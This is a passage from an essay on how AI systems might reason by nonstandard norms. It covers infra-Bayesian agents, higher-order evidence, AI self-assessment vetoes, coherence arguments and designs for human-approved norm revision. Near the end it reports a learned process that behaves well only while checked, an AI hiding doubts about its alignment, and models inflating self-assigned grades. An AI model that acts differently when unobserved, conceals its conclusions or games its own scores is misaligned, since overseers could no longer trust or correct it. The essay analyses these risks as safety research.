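The agent therefore still chooses black. The full rule ends by rescaling the whole set together, which makes no difference here.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice after learning that the ball is not yellow depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. If yellow had paid nothing, the record would be 0 for every function, and the agent would choose red both before and after the draw. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian therefore cannot update its beliefs without considering its goals.

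The worst-case rule can also make an agent too cautious. If its set contained every probability function, it would value a ticket on anything uncertain at nothing. The designer has to choose sets large enough to include the truth but small enough to guide action. The guarantees for learning still assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, although a set that leaves most of the world unspecified can meet this assumption more easily than a single function.

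Recent work has focused on those guarantees. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy study an agent that makes repeated decisions without knowing which set of probabilities describes their results. An adversary may choose any probabilities within the correct set and may respond to what has happened so far. The paper gives limits on the agent's regret, which is roughly how much less it earns than it could have guaranteed had it known the correct set from the start. The limits are not exact, but they show in which problems regret grows slowly enough for the agent to learn. The paper does not address how much computation this would take.

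An infra-Bayesian agent can learn which of its hypotheses fits the world, but it always judges plans by their worst case. If it gave up good opportunities for years because of a worst case that never occurred, it could come to favour a narrower hypothesis, but it could not conclude that its way of judging plans had been a mistake.

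## When a reasoner judges its own reasoning to be faulty

Before a reasoner can have good reason to replace its logic or its updating rule, it has to judge that the old one has failed, and that judgement may be mistaken. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's own reasoning was sound. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, gives the example of a climber who has checked several times that her anchor is secure and her rope is long enough for the descent. She then learns that the altitude may well have given her mild hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. If she in fact reasoned well, should she still believe that her rope is long enough?

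The climber doubts reasoning she has already done, unlike someone who expects a drug to distort her later credences. Her evidence also suggests that her belief was never justified, which ordinary reasons to change one's mind do not. For example, if you learn that a red light was shining on an object that looked red, you should stop believing that the object is red, but you were not unreasonable to believe it earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists more everyday sources of doubts like the climber's, including fatigue, bias and disagreement with someone equally thoughtful and well informed.

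### Three answers to a credible warning

On the defeat view, which Lasonen-Aarnio takes to be the majority view, a credible warning removes the justification for a belief even if the original reasoning was sound. The climber should therefore stop believing that her rope is long enough. Keeping the belief while accepting that her evidence does not support it is called epistemic akrasia. She could then conclude that her evidence happened to be misleading this time, and dismiss every other warning about her reasoning the same way. Grajner and Schmidt defend a rule against such combinations in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*.

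In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is always irrational but rejects the defeat view. His fixed-point thesis is that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality, however good the evidence for them may seem. The thesis covers only a priori matters, which people can know without relying on experience.

1. Suppose that someone's situation requires her to believe B and also permits her to believe that B is irrational.
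2. Then some fully rational state of mind includes the belief that B is irrational.
3. Since her situation requires B, that state of mind also includes B.
4. So a fully rational state of mind is akratic, which is impossible.

Titelbaum extends this result by considering rules such as "believe what an authority tells you". If an authority tells you that it is irrational to believe anything on an authority's word, the rule requires you to believe this, and you become akratic. An exception for statements that contradict this rule is not enough, because several rules together can produce the same problem. He concludes that every rule of rationality needs an exception for falsehoods about what rationality requires.

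In one of Titelbaum's examples, Jane believes that "not-p or not-q" is false and also believes not-q. These beliefs are inconsistent, but a logic teacher has persuaded her that the combination is acceptable. According to Titelbaum, no teacher could make it rational for her to hold both beliefs, or to believe that she may hold them.

Another of Titelbaum's examples makes the thesis harder to accept. Greg solves an arithmetic problem correctly, and then a thousand expert mathematicians tell him his answer is wrong. On Titelbaum's view, Greg would make a rational mistake by giving up his answer. Titelbaum admits that this "feels preposterous", and suggests as a fallback that Greg may have no fully rational response. The thesis also gives Greg no way to find out whether he calculated correctly. Titelbaum replies that other rules, such as those of arithmetic, serve that purpose.

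Lasonen-Aarnio instead allows that it can be rational to hold a belief while judging it to be irrational, a position known as level-splitting. She points out that, under modus ponens, someone with misleading evidence that the rule is invalid should still, it seems, believe its conclusion. If this person should suspend judgement under another correct rule, the correct rules conflict. We could combine them into one rule that covers every possible warning, but probably nobody could state it or use it as a guide. We could also add a rule that ranks the others, but someone might then get evidence against the ranking, and we would need yet another rule. She concludes that it is sometimes rational to follow a correct rule despite strong evidence that doing so is a mistake. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that her main argument does not work against some versions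 of the defeat view.

Brian Weatherson defends a similar separation in ethics. In his example, brilliant professors have given Frances excellent evidence that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe asks where her flatmate is, and she can save her flatmate only by lying. Weatherson thinks Frances should lie but also believe that lying is wrong. He writes in *Normative Externalism* that people should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Claire Field's 2020 review of the book). Titelbaum objects that any reason Frances has to believe her professors is equally a reason to act as they advise.

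Level-splitters can still criticize a climber who ignores the warning. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, argues that akratic people tend to disregard conclusive and conspicuous reasons, which is a bad disposition even when the particular belief they keep fits their evidence. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, offer several families of counterexamples to the claim that akrasia is always irrational, and note that some defenders of the claim already accept a few exceptions.

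### An AI agent that keeps a conclusion it judges unjustified

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, treats this dispute as a question about design. In the paper's example, an AI agent examines a software library's code and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of the functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, without identifying any error, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The warning is misleading, but the agent cannot know that. Its self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is unsafe.

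A designer may want an agent to give up a belief whenever it judges the reasoning behind that belief to be faulty, a rule that Agolli calls Self-Assessment Authority. The simplest way to build this is a veto that withdraws any conclusion that fails the self-assessment. A ban on akrasia (keeping a belief while judging its reasoning faulty) does not by itself support the veto, because the agent could also comply by giving up its negative assessment.

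The veto is easier to defend as a general policy. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either keep all the conclusions it has been warned about or drop them all. If the warnings are usually right, it does better to drop the conclusions. Lasonen-Aarnio uses a similar argument to explain what is wrong with ignoring warnings. To give up only their faulty beliefs, people would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice, and she thinks humans normally cannot do this.

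Agolli argues that "dissociated" AI agents may be possible. In such an agent, the process that decides which conclusions to keep would use an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound, but the process that assesses the reasoning would have no access to that signal.

Some experiments make this plausible. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a language model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own judgement of its answers scored 0.74. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives the words of its answer, predicts whether it will change that answer after contrary advice. But Agolli acknowledges that these studies measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound.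 Nobody has yet shown that any current system is dissociated.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli illustrates the argument with a thousand conclusions, all of which have received warnings. The agent's reasoning was faulty in 900 cases, where the warning is accurate, and sound in the other 100. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a faulty one and gets nothing for dropping either kind. Dropping everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores −800. If the internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the faulty ones, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50.

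When assessing its own reasoning, the reasoner cannot use the signal, but it has a separate clue, such as a favourable result from a fallible check. It approves a conclusion only when this clue is present.

| Signal | Clue | Sound | Faulty | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | drops | approves |
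| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | drops | rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But giving it a veto changes what the agent does only in the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep, and it is wrong in 57 of those. Adding the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

The negative assessments are still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the agent also gains a point for each correct conclusion it reports, loses a point for each faulty one, and can give up 0.2 points for a check that stops any faulty report. If it reports all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it scores 57 − 44 = 13 points. If it checks them first, it scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 undisputed conclusions would lose more points than it saved.

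These results depend on a very informative signal. With these scores, relying on the signal is better than dropping everything only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in faulty ones, and here it is 19 times as likely. If it appeared in 12 percent of the faulty cases instead of 5 percent, relying on it would score 95 − 108 = −13. The example proves that a veto can do harm, but we would need to measure real systems to know how often it does.

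### Why agreement is a poor target

A designer could instead reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, and let training determine which of them changes. Agolli objects that the agent would get the same reward whether training repaired it or made it worse. Suppose an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries in the ledger share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, so the conclusion has no support. The agent correctly judges that its conclusion is faulty but keeps it anyway. This conflict has the same form as the one about the software library, but here the agent should drop its conclusion.

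Agolli illustrates the point with two groups of a thousand conclusions that have received warnings. In both groups, 100 of the conclusions are sound, the agent keeps 140, and the self-assessment rejects everything. The groups differ only in that 95 of the 140 are sound in group A and 45 in group B. Letting the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions lowers the agent's score from 50 to 0 in group A and raises it from −50 to 0 in group B. Training the self-assessment to approve whatever the agent keeps would increase its correct verdicts from 900 to 950 in group A but reduce them to 850 in group B. Conflicts between the agent and its self-assessment are equally common in both groups, so their frequency doesn't show which change would help.

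No study has trained a model for exactly this kind of agreement, but Agolli cites related failures. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that when language models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback, they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In a 2025 study by David Africa and Hans Ting, models were rewarded based on the grades they gave themselves, and those grades rose without matching gains in accuracy.

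### Comparative authority

Under Agolli's alternative, Comparative Authority, a negative self-assessment should make the agent examine a conclusion but not automatically withdraw it. A designer who wants to give the self-assessment a veto needs evidence that this would help the agent separate sound from faulty reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should also have access to the signal, or to the agent's record of keeping sound conclusions. It needs to retain some checks of its own, or it would merely repeat the agent's verdicts. Meanwhile, the agent can act more cautiously than its beliefs require, for example by marking a finding as contested or postponing an irreversible step.

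An agent should not blindly obey a fallible checker. I think Agolli's most useful point is that a checker's overall accuracy is the wrong measure of how much authority it should have.

Agolli suggests four tests:

1. Collect investigations known to be sound or faulty, including true conclusions reached by bad reasoning. Measure how well a signal separates the sound from the faulty ones among conclusions that the self-assessment rejects after a warning.
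2. Alter the signal inside a model and see whether it keeps different conclusions while its self-assessment stays the same. Then alter the evaluator's record and look for the opposite pattern.
3. Compare a veto, a reward for agreement, and a self-assessment that uses the signal alongside its own checks, on cases that none of the training included.
4. Question the model about its errors in several ways, to find out whether its self-assessment has changed or only what it reports.

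The second test would also help show whether such a system has a belief and a conflicting judgement about it, or just two inconsistent outputs. Agolli's advice to designers applies in either case.

### Evidence against a basic rule

These arguments are mostly about particular conclusions, so applying them to a reasoner that doubts one of its basic rules is an extrapolation. Suppose a program infers B from "A or B" and "not-A", as classical logic allows, and many logicians with excellent track records then tell it that this step is invalid.

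On the defeat view, the program should stop relying on the step. This protects it if the logicians are right, but if they are wrong, it loses a good rule and may find it hard to discover the mistake. For example, it might work out that either the logicians' proof or one of their assumptions is faulty, and then find no fault in the proof. It would need the step it has given up to conclude that an assumption is faulty.

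The defeat view also has trouble with warnings about itself. Littlejohn (2014) discusses a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also advises readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends another. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson suggests that advice about which magazine to follow should take priority. A program that followed this suggestion could abandon a good policy for handling warnings because of one misleading warning. Adam Elga would instead exempt such a policy from its own advice, but this would protect a bad policy just as well as a good one.

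On Titelbaum's view, the program should keep the step and reject the testimony if the step is valid. If the step is invalid, the program was already making a rational mistake by using it. But a program with a bad rule could be equally sure that its rule was good and dismiss every correction. Hofweber's argument that a logic can defend itself has a similar weakness, because bad rules pass its test too. Titelbaum's thesis may also not apply to this case, since someone who agrees with Quine that logic depends partly on experience can deny that its rules are a priori. And because Titelbaum assumes classical logic, his argument gives no independent reason to think that rationality requires classical rules.

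If level-splitting is right and the step is valid, the program can rationally keep using the step while believing that it is probably invalid. This protects a good rule from misleading testimony. But a program built to keep its rules whatever it believed about them would also keep bad ones, even after correctly identifying the fault. If the program can edit its own code, the designer has to decide whether its beliefs about its rules may guide the edits. If they may, the program will probably delete the step, which is the rational response on the defeat view. Otherwise, it will never revise a rule because of evidence.

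Comparative Authority would require a record of whether the rule's results were right when critics disputed them. A program can collect such a record for an updating rule by comparing predictions with what happened. Collecting one for a rule of logic is harder, because judging which disputed inferences were sound requires a logic. Rival logicians may agree about finite calculations, but those calculations will not settle what to do about the liar paradox.

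Agolli's distinction between belief and action is easier to apply. The program could keep using the disputed step, mark every conclusion that depends on it, and check those conclusions by other means before acting on them. It could also put off deleting the step from its code, or at least save a copy that someone could restore.

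## What would change if an advanced AI reasoned by other norms

Disputes over a machine's basic rules matter only if capable machines might end up with rules unlike ours. Many people who work on AI safety have expected capable machines to come to follow the standard rules, because they think an agent that breaks the rules of probability or chooses inconsistently keeps losing things it wants.

### The pressure to avoid exploitation

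In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and act much like the rational agents of economics. Yudkowsky develops the idea through examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Offered a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. This strategy is dominated, meaning that another would have been better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

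Another example concerns risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time.

Suppose an agent with these preferences has a switch set to "$1 million", and a coin toss will decide whether it gets to play. Before the toss, it pays a penny to move the switch to "90 percent chance of $5 million". If it gets to play, it now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back, which leaves it two pennies poorer than if it had left the switch alone.

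Levine suggests that competition may select for agents without such weaknesses, and that reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, also favors them because it scores actions with a numerical reward. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent, but Yudkowsky answers that people might be unable to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a very capable machine, so it would look consistent to them.

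### Gaps in preferences

In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley replied that none of the theorems people usually cite implies that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk pursuing dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms about preferences and does not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's credences but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

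Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley gives the counterexample of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, their preferences have a gap, which no utility function can represent, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

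A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. Thornley's agent avoids losing the dollar by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It keeps the album, and loses nothing it preferred, since it did not prefer the egg to the album. Johan Gustafsson uses exploitation arguments like this one to defend the standard axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. If the egg example succeeds, it weakens those arguments too.

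One could object that the agent now acts exactly as if it preferred the album to the egg. Its choices may look more complete as it turns down more options. That would bring it closer to maximizing some utility function, though which one would depend on the offers it happened to receive.

People also dispute independence, the axiom behind the switch example. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues that an agent can drop it without becoming exploitable. For instance, the agent with the switch could decide before the toss to leave it on "90 percent chance of $5 million" and stick to that. It would pay one penny and get what it paid for. The post adds that the agents least inclined to change themselves may be ones that violate independence.

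*Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, a paper by Adam Elga and Gustafsson from the same month, supports the opposite view. According to a summary, agents that treat unknown odds differently from known ones are exploitable under very general conditions. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid bets with unknown odds, so this result seems to count against them. But their updating rule makes them keep to their plans. Whether that is an adequate defense depends largely on whether a rational agent may let options it no longer has affect what it chooses now.

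### Bets that nobody settles

Both sides of this debate take classical logic for granted. Yudkowsky argues that credences in two events should add up to 1 if exactly one must happen. But credences of 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A are safe from exploitation if there is a chance that neither bet pays. An agent that wants to avoid exploitation therefore has reason to fit its credences to how people actually settle its bets, which may differ from how the correct logic would settle them.

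Reasoning by other norms would not change the answers to most practical questions. A trading program whose credences in "the share price will rise" and "it will not rise" add up to 1.3 will lose money until someone fixes it. The same program could have strange credences in the liar sentence, or in "this borderline swatch is red", for as long as it runs, because nobody pays out on bets about them. If an advanced AI does come to reason by other norms, we should expect its answers to differ mainly on questions that no payment, measurement or score ever settles.

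AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* raises two further doubts. The pressure to be coherent applies only to things with preferences that their choices could frustrate. Also, any history of behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function, because a function could rank that exact history above every other. Knowing that an AI will be coherent therefore lets us predict very little unless we also know something about its goals.

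### How language models behave now

Language models already depart from the textbook account of ideal reasoning. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites two studies from the same year. Yamin and colleagues gave models decision tasks involving probabilities and found a systematic mismatch between the models' stated probabilities and their decisions. Ge and colleagues offered models risky choices and found that their decisions departed substantially from expected-utility maximization and varied a great deal with the wording of the prompt and the model used.

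Kang proposes that language models follow a different rule, posterior sampling. Suppose a player thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its opponent will return cooperation and a 30 percent chance that it will always defect. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action that is best given both possibilities. A posterior sampler picks one of the possibilities at random, with those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. As evidence makes the player nearly certain of one possibility, the two rules come to lead to the same action.

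Kang tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, by having it play against itself in five repeated games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game about marketing promotions. Depending on the procedure, the model answered the prompt directly, predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, or sampled a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and planned ahead against it. Kang's theory predicts that looking one move ahead is enough to reach a stable outcome of a single round, but not to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, while planning ahead can do both. The simulations matched these predictions. But Kang built posterior sampling into the planning procedure, so its success does not show that models reason this way unprompted.

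A model that breaks a norm may be following another one or may just be making mistakes. Suppose it gives A a probability of 80 percent and not-A a probability of 50 percent. Someone who thinks A might be both true and false could coherently assign these probabilities, but would need to give "A and not-A" a probability of 30 percent. If the model gives the contradiction 2 percent, its answers don't fit that logic either. If a rewording changes its answers to 60 and 40, or if it withdraws them once someone points out that they add up to more than 100 percent, they were probably a mistake.

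By these tests, the sensitivity to wording that Ge and colleagues found looks more like failure than like following another norm. The mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found is harder to classify, because the models may choose by a rule other than maximization, or the probabilities they state may not be the ones that guide their choices. Neither study suggests that models have given up classical logic.

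### Theorems and predictions that assume the wrong norms

Economists proved that players who update by conditionalization and always choose the best action given their beliefs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. That theorem does not apply to posterior samplers. Kang proved a similar one for them, assuming that their initial beliefs give some weight to how the others actually play and that the game is not of a type that includes rock-paper-scissors. Other guarantees about ideal agents, such as a proof that a maximizer will keep some safeguard, would also have to be proved anew for posterior samplers, and the attempt may fail.

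Predictions can also go wrong. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability that a patient has the condition, tells the agent each value, and notes the value at which the agent switches treatments. At that probability, the treatments must look equally good to the agent.

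Suppose treatment 1 can cure only patients who have the condition, and treatment 2 only those who do not. Everyone agrees that treatment 2 cures 60 percent of the patients it can help. The agent switches treatments when the probability of the condition is 0.6. If p is the agent's estimate of treatment 1's cure rate among patients with the condition, then 0.6 × p = 0.4 × 0.6, so p is 0.4.

But an infra-Bayesian agent that thinks the rate could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8 would change treatments at the same point, because it judges treatment 1 by its worst case. An observer who assumed it was an ordinary Bayesian would expect it to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if treatment 1 cures a patient with the condition. The agent would want at least 80 cents, because the worst case for a seller is a cure rate of 0.8. The theorem covers only the model implied by an agent's successful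 choices, and the observer's mistake was to treat that model as the agent's credence.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. Levine notes that if the goal is unknown, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model. If the agent's norms are unknown as well, even more combinations fit.

### Epistemology as a safety problem

Some differences in norms would never lead to a failed prediction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says the designers of a very powerful AI must choose its epistemology as well as its goals and decision theory. Its epistemology includes its prior, its other assumptions about the world and its theory of anthropics, which governs what it infers from the fact that it exists as an observer.

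Theories of anthropics can assign very different credences given the same evidence. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You know you are one of the people it created, but you cannot look for others. On some theories your credence in tails should be 1/2, and on others 1000/1001. No observation you can make will show which theory is right. Similar reasoning affects estimates of how long humanity will last, so an AI and its designers could share all their data and still disagree about which risks are urgent if they held different theories. Two logical inductors can likewise disagree forever about a sentence their axioms do not settle, but their disagreement need not affect any decision.

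Bostrom writes that the purpose of superintelligence is "to make mincemeat out of our ignorance and folly", so he does not want designers simply to copy their own views into the machine. This makes the problem harder, because an AI might reach conclusions that look wrong to us whether its norms are better or worse than ours.

Paul Christiano worries about priors that nobody chose. *Notes on Learning the Prior* restates and criticizes his argument, which starts from the claim that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses a prior, and not a very good one. Christiano expects such a system to learn a better prior and then use that. One of his examples is a predictor like Solomonoff's, but with a programming language that requires every character to be typed ten times. To add some numbers, suppose the best explanation of the data takes 100 characters in an ordinary language and 1,000 in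 this one. An interpreter for the ordinary language takes 30 characters, or 300 with the repetition. Together, the interpreter and the ordinary program take only 400 characters, so the predictor gives them far more weight than the direct version. The ordinary language then determines most of what the predictor expects.

Christiano argues that in a realistic system, the better prior might belong to a learned process with its own goals. That process could predict well as long as people can check the answers, and do something else when they cannot. Even without such goals, a prior that works on questions with checkable answers might generalize badly to others. Christiano would rather give the system a good prior from the start, so that nothing it learns can outperform the system by using a better one.

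In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses whether people must understand how philosophy works before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AIs' philosophical and strategic judgement will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. Dai thinks people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, which makes it doubtful that the same techniques will automate both. If Hlobil is right that logicians revise their theories more like philosophers than like scientists, AIs might also lag in choosing a logic.

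Safety training could make this worse. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* considers an AI that learns to treat aligning itself with human values as correct, or at least not wrong. The AI might suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on this belief. It might profess general uncertainty about ethics but exempt its own values, which would distort its thinking about AI values in general. Or it might conclude that certainty about the belief is unjustified and hide that conclusion. The post also describes a similar conflict between good philosophical judgement and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

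### Whether training would remove the errors

A developer might reply that bad reasoning leads to bad results, so ordinary training will remove it. *Superintelligence 25*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's list, reports that Christiano argued that people don't need to resolve decision theory before they build human-level AI. One participant pointed out that many living things thrive with very poor models of the world and people with confused beliefs have often acted well.

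This last observation also counts against the reply, because if a creature can succeed with bad norms, pressure to succeed will not remove them. Training corrects the errors that affect an AI's score, and an AI that reasons badly about anthropics or the liar paradox may score as well as one that reasons perfectly.

Even in mathematics, a benchmark score can be misleading. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that has a high pass rate because its benchmark consists mostly of short, formulaic problems. A mathematician needs it to prove one difficult lemma, a task on which it has never been usefully tested. The mathematician will at least notice the failure when the tool produces no proof, whereas a bad theory of anthropics would still produce an answer, and nothing about that answer would reveal the problem.

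The developer's reply is convincing for norms that an AI constantly uses on questions with known answers, since an AI that rejected modus ponens would hardly be able to write software. The reply is much less convincing for norms that matter only when nobody knows the answer.

### What a proof checker can settle

In some subjects, people can rely on an AI's result without knowing which norms it reasoned by. In what Levine calls industrial mathematics, for example, AI systems take part in proof and discovery, and the output often includes a formal proof that a machine can check.

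The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by one of its fixed rules, whether an AI found the steps by careful deduction, by guessing or by reasoning in a paraconsistent logic. Lean also gives rival logicians some common ground. Its basic rules do not include "A or not-A", which users derive from an additional axiom. Because Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, an intuitionist can check whether the proof uses a principle she rejects.

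A proof checker can also verify claims about how programs reason. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean to formalize cooperation between programs like FairBot, with an automated system that writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

However, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Levine warns that a tool may produce a correct proof of a weaker statement than the user intended. For a well-known conjecture, mathematicians can compare the formal statement with the one they have been trying to prove for years. No such statement exists for "classical logic is the best logic" or "this evidence is good enough to act on". We could formalize Priest's scoring method and have Lean confirm that classical logic outscores a paraconsistent rival 155 to 138. But Lean would only be checking the arithmetic, and people disagree about the scores and weights.

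### Three designs

A designer could keep all of an AI's norms fixed, keep a small core fixed and let the AI revise the rest, or let the AI revise its norms only with human approval.

| | All norms fixed | Fixed core, revisable layers | Revision with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proofs about the AI** | Remain valid | Remain valid if they depend only on the core | Need checking after each revision |
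| **A bad norm** | Stays | Stays if it is in the core | Stays unless reviewers accept a replacement |
| **A persuasive but bad argument for change** | Cannot change the norms | Can change a layer | Can change the norms if it persuades reviewers |
| **What the designer needs** | The right norms from the start | A good rule for changing layers | Reviewers who can judge the proposals |

Fixing all the norms makes an AI easiest to analyse, but the designer has to get everything right at the start, including anthropics, on which experts disagree. Fixing every norm may also be impossible. In Christiano's example, the programming language never changes, but most of the predictions come from another language inside it. Similarly, a developer could fix a network's architecture and training method without fixing the norms the trained network follows.

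A fixed core with replaceable layers avoids some of these problems, but the AI needs a rule for deciding when to change a layer. Bostrom mentions that an AI could similarly start with a simplified decision theory and replace it with a more advanced one after meeting certain criteria. The designer has to write those criteria in advance. Switching to whichever updating rule has predicted best is reasonable for weather forecasts, but no record of predictions will show which theory of anthropics is right.

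Human approval could fill this gap. Bostrom asks whether people should review an AI's plans before it carries them out, and he suggests that another AI, which only answers questions, could forecast what the first would do. *Superintelligence 25* doubts that such review would remain feasible. It might work while a team of programmers oversees a single AI, but not with trillions of AIs that are each smarter and faster than a person. An AI that does not fully understand people's values may also be unable to point out the parts of its plan they would dislike.

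The shortage of reviewers is less serious for norms than for plans, because an AI would propose a new logic far less often than a new plan. But a single change of logic could affect thousands of later conclusions. Before approving a change, reviewers could run the old and new rules on the same past cases and examine every conclusion that differs. If the hospital's program proposed switching to LP, for example, they would see that the program could no longer work out which fridge held the vaccine, and they could ask for a rule that keeps this inference.

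The reviewers are fallible checkers too, so by Agolli's test they should have a veto only if it helps separate good revisions from bad ones among those the AI would otherwise make. They could measure this on past revisions whose results are now known. A new theory of anthropics would have no such results, and a very capable AI might be able to make either side of the argument sound convincing.
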